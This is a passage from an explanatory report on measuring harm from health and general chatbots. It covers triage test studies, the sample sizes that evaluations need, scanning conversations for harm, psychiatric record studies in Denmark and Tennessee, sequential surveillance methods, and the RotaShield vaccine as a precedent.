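Tests on written cases avoid one difficulty of record reviews, because doctors can agree on the right answer before the AI gives its own. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 cases and asked it to choose one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. They ran each case in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care.

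In emergencies with only one right answer, the chatbot told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses, the 52% in the example above. But the 64 responses came from 16 variants of each of only four cases, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta), all 128 of the chatbot's responses were correct. Pooling the two sets lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the rate among real users, because the researchers did not choose these six illnesses to match the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

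The mix of cases can affect overall accuracy just as strongly. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

The variants revealed failures that a single version of each case would have missed. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13% of responses when someone close to the patient played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. In another case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis hotline banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, although these results have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

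OpenAI disputed the test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that it had built the chatbot for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users leave out information, so the chatbot is unlikely to do better with them than with complete, carefully written cases.

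### The same cases in a different format

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basic versions of the 60 cases. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of responses. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as messages a patient might send and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when they kept those messages but required a one-letter answer.

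The 50% figure makes the free-text answers look more dangerous than they were. The typical advice to the diabetic patient without test results was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or could not be checked. The AI judges that scored the answers classed this as care within 24 to 48 hours, so it counted as a miss. In every free-text miss, the advice was to be seen the same day. A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to classify, and rated 20 as safe.

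The doctor also disagreed with the reference answer for asthma because the patient could still speak in full sentences, but Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases. Much of the original 52% therefore depends on a disputed judgement about one illness. The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, however, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's product was safe. Using 17% instead of 52% lowers the illustrative rate of harm from 16 to about 5 per million.

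Two other tests from 2026 covered more conditions and newer models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases, including 28 emergencies. The chatbots, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%). They often identified severe deterioration but did not classify it as an immediate emergency because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. They reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so a user couldn't have spotted the errors from the reported confidence.

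The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. It is this wide because all the chatbots were tested on the same 28 emergencies. With 415 unrelated emergencies, it would have been only about 3% to 8%.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. The table compares the results.

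| Test | AI tested | High-risk or emergency responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, main cases | ChatGPT Health | 64 | 52% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 128 | 0% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original format | Six newer models | 48 | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, free answers | Six newer models | 48 | 50% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 415 | 5.5% |
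| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 16% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 50 | 22% |

The rates vary too much to support a single figure for how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they suggest that even recent models make this mistake often enough for a test of a few hundred varied cases to detect it.

Reviewer disagreement limits how precise such tests can be. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the psychiatric cases, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. If doctors can't agree on the right answer, a chatbot's apparent error may be a reasonable opinion. The disagreement affects emergencies less. Among cases that at least three quarters of the clinicians called emergencies, the under-triage rate was still only 8.1%.

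Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than necessary. This is usually the safer mistake, but if a chatbot sends too many people to hospital, emergency departments fill up and users may learn to ignore its advice.

### When people describe the symptoms themselves

In all these triage tests, researchers gave the AI the relevant facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a study in which ordinary people had to supply them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written cases from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what level of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

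| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing the level of care.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important details. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of its conversations. Users often failed to pick it out, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

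In the chain from hazard to harm, P(bad answer) therefore depends on the user as well as the model. A test that uses complete case descriptions can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Using another AI to play the patient doesn't solve the problem, because the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which cases real people would find hard.

However, the participants were not ill, and real patients can feel their own symptoms and have more reason to answer questions carefully. The models are also old. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI made this objection to an earlier study, probably this one, and said it had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may do more to draw out missing details. In the test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free answers included a direct question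 to the patient, but nobody answered it. Repeating the UK study with current models would show whether such questions close the gap.

### Severe errors are mostly omissions

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A panel of 29 doctors rated the harm from doing each one wrongly or failing to do it. An error counted as severe only if every doctor who rated that action agreed.

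The researchers tested 31 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer, so a provider can't assume that an upgrade reduces the risk.

Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. A reviewer who looks only for dangerous statements would miss most of these, and the LearnLM message audit has the same weakness. To find omissions, reviewers have to decide beforehand what a good answer must include. Wu and colleagues also found that models that avoided recommending anything of doubtful value tended to be less safe, because they also left out necessary steps.

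The study is unusual because it compares the models with the alternatives. A rule that always reassured the patient and recommended nothing would have made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any model. Ten generalist doctors, who could search the internet but not use AI, answered some of the same questions. On an overall measure of safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the doctors and the worst scored 19.2 points lower. A health service whose patients rarely see a specialist could therefore reduce harm by using a good model, even if that model still makes severe errors.

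These error rates don't apply to chatbot users in general, because doctors wrote the questions, which were hard enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion. The rates also measure potential harm, since no patient received the models' advice.

### How many test cases are enough

A test on a few hundred emergencies could be very informative if the chatbot gave no bad answers. With 520 emergencies, the rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than about 1 in 174. In the example at the start, replacing 52% with that rate reduces the harm from 16 per million users to about 0.17. Even if the other three numbers were all three times too low, the harm would be only about 5 per million. No trial of realistic size could establish such a low limit. But the limit holds only if the test emergencies resemble the ones users bring and differ enough from each other to count as 520 separate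 cases.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the statistical power of eight common safety test sets of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Most of them test how models handle dangerous requests rather than health questions. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, these sets have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model.

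The medical tests are much smaller. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each chatbot at most 28 emergencies. Detecting a fall in under-triage from 5.5% to 2.75% would take about 820 emergencies per chatbot, by the formula for comparing two rates. Giving both chatbots the same cases can reduce that number, but 28 would still be far too few.

Testers often try to increase the number of test prompts by rewording existing ones. Kaur calculates that prompts in groups of 25 similar ones, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, provide only about 29% as much information as the same number of unrelated prompts. Kaur also compared two of the test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. A test that finds no failures, regardless of its size, can't put an upper limit on how often the tool fails on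 kinds of questions the test leaves out.

Running more cases costs little, as the model's answers for all 1,469 Penda consultations cost $7.81. Expert review takes much more work, and Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 ratings for only 100 cases. Testers should therefore spend the experts' time on new situations rather than on more versions of one case, such as an asthma attack.

In farming, a computer could do some of the checking. A tester could pair 50 common herbicides with 100 crops, ask a chatbot about all 5,000 combinations, and compare the answers with the product labels. At Penda's cost per answer, the test would come to less than $30, and it could have revealed the advice that killed Wu's sesame.

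A systematic search of this kind covers only the dangers somebody has thought to list. It would miss a chatbot that recommends the right herbicide in English but the wrong one in a local language, unless the tester also varied the language. Adding region, season, spraying method and spelling mistakes would soon produce millions of combinations. Testers can choose among them by sampling questions from real conversations, but a new tool has none until people start using it.

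## Surveillance of tools in use

Surveillance is the continuing collection and analysis of data on harm once a tool has millions of users. It can draw on far more people than any trial, including users who ask questions the testers never thought of, but the data are split between organisations. The provider has the conversations but seldom learns what happened afterwards. Hospitals, schools and farm agencies record poisonings, self-harm and lost crops, usually without knowing whether a chatbot contributed.

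Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, describes asking other researchers for data on harm to real patients who had used health chatbots, and finding little. Usage data and feedback go to the vendors, who treat them as commercially sensitive. Hospitals may also hold back what they know because of confidentiality rules or fear for their reputation.

### Ways to join conversations and outcomes

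The most informative method is to ask users for permission to match their chat logs with their medical, school or farm records. Researchers at UC San Francisco and Stanford plan to do this with psychiatric patients to learn which came first, the illness or the heavy chatbot use, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. One of the researchers, Karthik Sarma, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania rather than a cause, and long nights with a chatbot could be a symptom too. Timestamped logs can help settle the order of events, which patients may misremember.

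A provider needs 30,000 users who agree to the linkage to have a good chance of seeing one case of a harm that affects one in 10,000. If one user in ten agrees, it has to ask 300,000. The largest tools have enough users for that, but the people who agree may not be the ones at risk. For example, someone hiding an eating disorder from her family would probably refuse.

A linked file is also more sensitive than either set of records alone, because people tell chatbots things they haven't told their doctor. An independent body could match the two sets using coded identities and release only totals. Small totals can still identify someone, as when a published figure of one poisoning in one village in one week lets neighbours work out who it was.

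Clinicians could ask patients about their AI use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests asking which models they use, how often and for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* offers a structured way to do this in mental health care.

If hospitals asked every patient about chatbot use, they could compare the answers of those with a suspected harm to those without it. Suppose 40% of farmers admitted with pesticide poisoning had consulted a chatbot about spraying in the previous week, compared with 10% of other farmers who had sprayed that week. Researchers would need only about 29 farmers in each group to detect a gap this large with the usual 80% power. Such a study needs few people because it starts with those who have already come to harm.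 But poisoned farmers may try harder than the others to remember what advice they took. The answers also stay in the medical record, and patients who worry that a parent or an insurer might read them may deny using a chatbot.

A provider could also contact a random sample of users a few weeks after their conversations, much as the Penda team phoned its patients. This would give the number of users among whom the harms were counted, which hospital records can't supply. The provider would again need about 30,000 replies, and it would have to check the sample against a death register because people who have died can't reply. Contacting users can also harm them. For example, if a girl has told a chatbot about violence at home, the person who hurts her may see the follow-up message.

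The method that intrudes least on privacy uses no individual data. A provider could publish how many questions it gets each week about a given herbicide in each district, and the farm agency could compare that with reported crop losses. The drawback is that district totals dilute any harm to the tool's users. If 5% of people in a district use an app and it triples their risk of poisoning, total poisonings in the district rise by only 10%, which a wet month could easily hide.

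### Scanning conversations and the base-rate problem

Software can read every conversation, which no team of people could do. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. On its alignment blog, OpenAI now describes AI judges that review millions of conversations, explain what went wrong and infer the effect on the user, though they can infer it only from the text.

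A more basic difficulty with scanning is that when harmful conversations are rare, most flags can be false even if the scanner is accurate. A scanner's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, meaning it contains a hazardous answer, and the scanner has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of those 10,089 flags would be correct.

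| Harmful conversations | Specificity | True flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

The last row shows why it helps to scan a group in which harm is more common, such as users who have already mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. The scanner is no better than in the first row, but about half its flags are correct.

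A provider that handles 100 million conversations a week would need about 840 full-time reviewers to check its flags, at two minutes per flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. A second automatic check would reduce the number of flags people have to review. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81 true flags and 100 false ones per million conversations. In practice, two language models often misclassify the same phrases, so the reduction would be smaller.

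### Correcting the count by hand

Estimating a rate does not require reading every flag, but a provider that counted every flagged conversation as harmful would report a rate of about one in 99, a hundred times too high. In principle, an analyst can subtract the expected number of false flags, but this requires an extremely accurate figure for specificity. If the analyst assumed 99.1% when the true figure was 99.0%, the estimate would still be 12 times too high.

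It is safer to have people read a random sample of the flags. In a sample of 1,000 from the 10,089 flags, they would find about nine harmful conversations, which scales up to about 90 per million. With only nine cases, the plausible range is about 40 to 170. Reviewers also face a base-rate problem, since a reviewer who wrongly judged 1% of the harmless conversations to be harmful would add about ten false cases to the nine true ones. At least two people should therefore read every conversation that is counted as a case.

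The harmful conversations that the scanner missed are harder to find, because in the example there are only ten among 989,911 unflagged conversations. If reviewers read 1,000 of these and found no harmful ones, the rule of three would still allow up to about 3,000 missed cases per million. To bring that down to 100, they would have to read nearly 30,000 and still find none. It takes less work to start from confirmed harms, look up the conversations and check whether the scanner flagged them, but the provider needs the hospital's or the farm agency's help to do that.

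Providers can also follow up users with confirmed flags to learn what happens after a bad answer. Ten million conversations would yield about 900 true flags. If the provider could follow up all 900 users and found none seriously harmed, the chance of serious harm after such an answer would be at most about one in 300. Tests on written cases can't measure this risk. The estimate might not hold for users whose conversations the scanner missed.

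### What OpenAI's figures count

The best-known figures from scanning conversations concern mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the totals at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

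OpenAI has since published less about how common such conversations are. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new percentages. At the earlier percentages, that would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million people. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), the company released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

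The percentages are so small that even rare false flags could greatly inflate them. A scanner that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce two thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease so rare that even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The announcement doesn't give the scanner's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI corrected for false flags.

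Even a perfect count would measure how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Someone who tells the chatbot about a plan to die may have made the plan long before opening the app. Suppose 12,000 of the 1.2 million users would attempt suicide within a month if ChatGPT didn't exist. With ChatGPT, the number might be 11,000 or 13,000, and the published figure would be 0.15% either way.

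In the announcement, OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%. On a set of difficult test conversations, 91% of the updated model's answers met the company's standard, compared with 77% before. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate how many people get a bad answer each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 65% cut doesn't show how many bad answers remain either, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate.

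OpenAI can do little to find out what became of these users. The company says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its reviewers may refer an imminent threat to other people to the police, but that it does not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. This is a reasonable choice, since a police visit could frighten someone in crisis or discourage others from confiding, but it means the company has no outcome to compare with the conversation.

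### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Hospital records, by contrast, contain outcomes but hardly any conversations. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region for harm from chatbots. The records held more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025, PsyPost reports. A search for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings found 181 notes about 126 patients. In 38 of these patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

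The 38 are about 0.07% of the patients, or one in 1,400. Reiter says the notes came from 1.5 million people, but that is roughly the population the service covers, not the number whose notes the researchers searched. Working out the risk of using a chatbot would require knowing how many of the patients used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that estimates for patients are largely absent, while surveys of the general population and of chatbot users suggest that 25% to 50% turn to chatbots for mental health.

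Those surveys suggest that the Danish notes miss most chatbot use. Only 0.23% of the patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, so if even one patient in ten had used one, the notes would have recorded about 2% of the users. Clinicians are more likely to write about a chatbot when it has caused trouble, so it would be wrong to estimate the total by multiplying the 38 cases by 50, or to conclude that chatbots harm 30% of users because there were 38 cases among the 126 patients whose notes mentioned one.

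The search would also miss a note that named only Gemini or Claude, a patient whose doctor never asked, and anyone who became ill or died without reaching the psychiatric service. The search period began before ChatGPT existed, so some of the 54,000 had no chance to be harmed by it. For all these reasons, 0.07% is too low as a measure of risk. However, some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway, and the researchers stress that they have not shown cause and effect. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". That seems likely, but the study can't show how many more there are. The number of such notes rose over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

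A newer study from Tennessee found a lower rate. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the patients' notes, kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and sorted 73 of them by hand. In 28, or 0.013% of all patients, chatbot use had made psychotic symptoms worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

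The Danish rate of 0.07% may be higher than Tennessee's 0.013% partly because the Danish team also counted suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and doctors in the two places may differ in how often they ask about AI. The gap therefore doesn't show that chatbots are five times as dangerous in Denmark. Bergson and colleagues write that the Tennessee figure "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance means very little, because OpenAI counts signs of psychosis or mania from any cause during one week, while the Tennessee study counts, over more than three years, patients whom a chatbot seems to have made worse.

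The Tennessee results are more useful for deciding whom to watch. Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, so surveillance that followed only people with a known diagnosis would have missed most of the group. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs.

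### Testing the same data every week

When data arrive continuously, evaluators want to check them often, because each week of delay may harm more people. But frequent checks cause false alarms, because the count of cases drifts above and below its expected value by chance, and one large enough deviation at any check triggers an alarm. An analyst who tests a harmless tool at the usual 5% level every week for a year has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in either direction.

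Vaccine researchers have a method for this. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink takes weekly feeds from electronic health records and monitors new childhood vaccines with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain how it works. Let E be the number of cases expected at the background rate and O the number observed so far. When O is greater than E, the analyst calculates

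O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

The formula compares the explanation that the tool makes no difference with the explanation that it multiplies the risk by O/E, the multiple that best fits the data. The result is the logarithm of how much more likely the observed count is under the second explanation, or zero when O is no greater than E. The test produces a signal as soon as the result reaches a threshold fixed in advance. A signal calls for investigation but doesn't prove harm.

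Suppose analysts expect 5 poisonings among the users of a farm app and observe 12, which is 2.4 times as many. The log-likelihood ratio is 12 × ln(2.4) − (12 − 5), or about 3.5. The observed count is therefore about 33 times as likely if the app multiplies the risk by 2.4 as it is if the app is harmless.

Whether 3.5 is enough depends on how long the analysts plan to keep looking, because a false alarm is more likely over a longer period. Kulldorff and Silva measure the length of surveillance by the number of cases expected by its end. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 3.468 if surveillance stops at 10 expected cases and 3.628 if it stops at 20.

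| Poisonings observed when 5 are expected | Value of the formula | Signal if surveillance ends at 10 expected cases | Signal if it ends at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.93 | No | No |
| 11 | 2.67 | No | No |
| 12 | 3.51 | Yes | No |
| 13 | 4.42 | Yes | Yes |

At this point, an analyst who checked the data only once would raise the alarm at 10 poisonings, two or three fewer than continuous checking requires.

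Watching for longer is usually worthwhile. If the app doubles the risk, the test has a 69% chance of detecting this by 10 expected cases and a 92% chance by 20. It detects larger increases much sooner. The app in the staggered rollout raised monthly poisonings from 10 to 30 per million users. With a million users and a limit of 20 expected cases, the test would signal after about eight days on average, when the app would have caused about five extra poisonings. Waiting until the end of the month would allow about 20. These figures assume that hospitals report cases immediately, and each month of reporting delay would add another 20 extra poisonings.

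In the standard version, a single case can trigger the alarm if it comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva show that requiring at least three cases is better. Ruling out the earliest alarms lets the analyst lower the threshold for later ones, from 3.628 to 3.288 in the longer watch, so the 12 poisonings would be enough to trigger the alarm. The test also becomes slightly more likely to detect a doubled risk, and detects it slightly sooner on average.

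*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of the method on known drug risks, using six years of records from about eight million insured Americans. The method detected the documented risks of four out of five drugs and flagged neither of the two drugs included as harmless controls.

Its weak point is E, the expected number of cases. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) explains that the usual version treats the background rate as known with certainty. If analysts expected 5 poisonings but the right number was 7, the value for 12 cases would be 1.5 instead of 3.5, and the signal would be false. The Vaccine Safety Datalink's own developers had trouble with this early on. When they tested the method on two whooping cough vaccines, the older one appeared safer, although researchers knew it caused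 more seizures. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this result to strong trends in the recorded seizure rates, most likely because clinics had become better at collecting data.

Background rates are likely to be less reliable for AI tools. People who confide in a chatbot at night are probably lonelier and more distressed than others of their age, so comparing them with the general population would produce a signal of harm even if the chatbot helped them. Researchers in Korea tested COVID-19 vaccines against background rates every month and ran further analyses whenever a result crossed the threshold (*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*). Evaluators of AI tools should expect to do the same. If a provider releases a tool in waves, the people still waiting for it can supply a better background rate.

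Cases can also be ruled out after they are counted. An agronomist may decide in September that drought, not herbicide, killed a crop lost in July. If two of the 12 poisonings were mistakes, the analysts raised the alarm after only 10 real cases. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, counting cases that are later ruled out increases the overall risk of a false alarm, but adding cases that earlier checks missed does not.

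### Comparing people with themselves

In self-controlled designs, researchers take people who came to harm and check whether it happened more often just after they used the tool than at other times. They don't need the background rate of harm in the general population. Because each person is compared with themselves, anything that stays the same about them, such as age, poverty or a chronic illness, can't distort the result.

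Suppose that farmers ask an app about spraying twice in a 140-day season, and that any poisoning caused by the advice happens within 14 days. Each farmer then has a risk period of 28 days. If 40 users are poisoned during the season and the app makes no difference, about 8 of the poisonings should fall in the risk period. If 16 do, the daily rate is about 2.7 times as high in the risk period as in the rest of the season (16/28 against 24/112). A version of MaxSPRT for such data tests whether more cases fall in the risk period than its share of the time would predict.

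The design works well for vaccines because a child gets one on a known date, for reasons that have little to do with how she feels that day. People consult an AI tool because of what is happening to them or what they are about to do. A farmer asks about pesticides when he is about to spray, so poisonings would follow questions even if every answer were perfect. Patients ask about chest pain because they have it, and some will be in hospital the next day. Evaluators could compare days when the farmer sprayed after asking the tool with days when he sprayed without asking. For the patient there may be no fair comparison, because the days without a question are mostly days without pain.

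The design fails when people use a tool every day. If a pupil opens a tutor daily and harm can follow within a week, every day of the term is a risk day, which leaves no other days for comparison. Shortening the risk period to a few hours would restore the comparison but miss most of the harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. These people are also among the heaviest users.

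Evaluators could compare the weeks when a person used an old model with the weeks when the same person used a new one. Ideally, they would do this while the new model is being released in stages, so that other changes, such as the start of exams, don't distort the comparison.

### Borrowing from drug safety

Reiter suggests that governments extend existing product-safety systems to chatbots and monitor more health records. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) gives a more detailed plan for AI medical devices in the United States. The plan would build on Sentinel, the system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to search electronic health data for harm from medical products. Hospitals with the same AI device would share a registry of outcomes. Software at each hospital would read the individual records and pass on only anonymous summaries, and the registry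 would alert the FDA, the manufacturer and the other hospitals if something looked wrong.

Under the plan, manufacturers would retest some devices on the data they had used for approval, at increasingly long intervals if the results stayed stable. For devices whose answers inherently vary, hospitals would monitor errors in use, including malfunctions that hurt nobody. Such malfunctions are much more common than injuries, so tracking them gives an earlier warning.

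Coleman and Pencina argue that hospitals will not carry out surveillance that burdens their staff, and that expensive requirements would favour rich hospitals over poor ones. The FDA has also said that it lacks the resources to expand such work much. They therefore propose monitoring only devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm, and making participation voluntary.

Limiting which tools to watch is sensible, but unpredictability is a poor criterion. The plan calls a device unpredictable if it gives different outputs for the same input. A chatbot that told every sesame grower to spray fomesafen would be predictable, yet it would destroy more crops than one that did so occasionally. The number of users and the severity of a possible mistake would be better criteria. The plan also covers only medical devices, so it would leave out farm apps, school tutors and probably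 most general chatbots.

The other objection is that surveillance produces false alarms. A system that watches 50 outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce two or three on average for a harmless tool. If the provider changes the model every two months and surveillance restarts each time, it will produce about 15 a year. Restarting also reduces statistical power, as it does in a staggered rollout. If an update ends surveillance at 5 expected cases instead of 10, the chance of detecting a doubled risk falls from 69% to 45%.

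False signals are quick to check, though, since a reviewer could read in an afternoon what the app told all 12 poisoned farmers. If none of them had asked about the product that poisoned them, the investigation could stop there, before any publicity frightened other farmers away from useful advice. The reviewer shouldn't work only for the provider, which has an interest in finding nothing.

Surveillance could reasonably begin with poisonings and self-harm, since hospitals already record both and tracking only a few narrow outcomes limits cost and false alarms. Hospital data would not have revealed the loss of Wu's sesame, but crop losses would take longer to add because the records are scattered among insurers and farm offices or don't exist.

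## What reports of individual harm can show

Many crop losses never enter an official record, but a farmer, neighbour or journalist may still report one. Such a report can reveal a harm that a trial of thousands missed. It is most convincing when the harm is unusual, follows soon after the advice and has a plausible mechanism.

A few cases of an unusual harm can stand out because its background rate is low. If a hospital expects one case of an illness every ten years and sees three in a single year, doctors should look for a cause, because chance alone would produce that many cases only about once in 6,500 years.

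### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

The best-known example is RotaShield, a withdrawn rotavirus vaccine whose serious side effect was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Before the vaccine was licensed in August 1998, researchers had seen five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 infants given a placebo, a difference that chance could explain. These figures came from 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a summary by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself.

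The CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. At the lower rate, a group of 7,000 had only about an even chance of including at least one case caused by the vaccine.

The trials did give doctors a reason to watch for the problem. The label listed intussusception as a possible side effect and included a request that doctors report cases to a national system, which also accepts reports from parents. Ten reports arrived between December 1998 and early June 1999, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*.

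By 7 July there were 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants, still no more than would be expected by chance. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* says that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June. Even if the vaccine was harmless, 14 to 16 infants would have been expected to develop the obstruction within a week of a dose. The reports included only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated by June.

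CDC was worried anyway, partly because it knew that doctors report only some cases, and partly because of the timing. Thirteen of the 15 infants fell ill after the first of the three doses, and 11 did so between three and five days after a dose. Doctors may be more likely to report an illness that begins soon after a vaccination, but that would not explain why none of the 15 infants fell ill in the first two days. Hospital data from Minnesota and California also suggested a higher risk, though they included too few cases to prove it.

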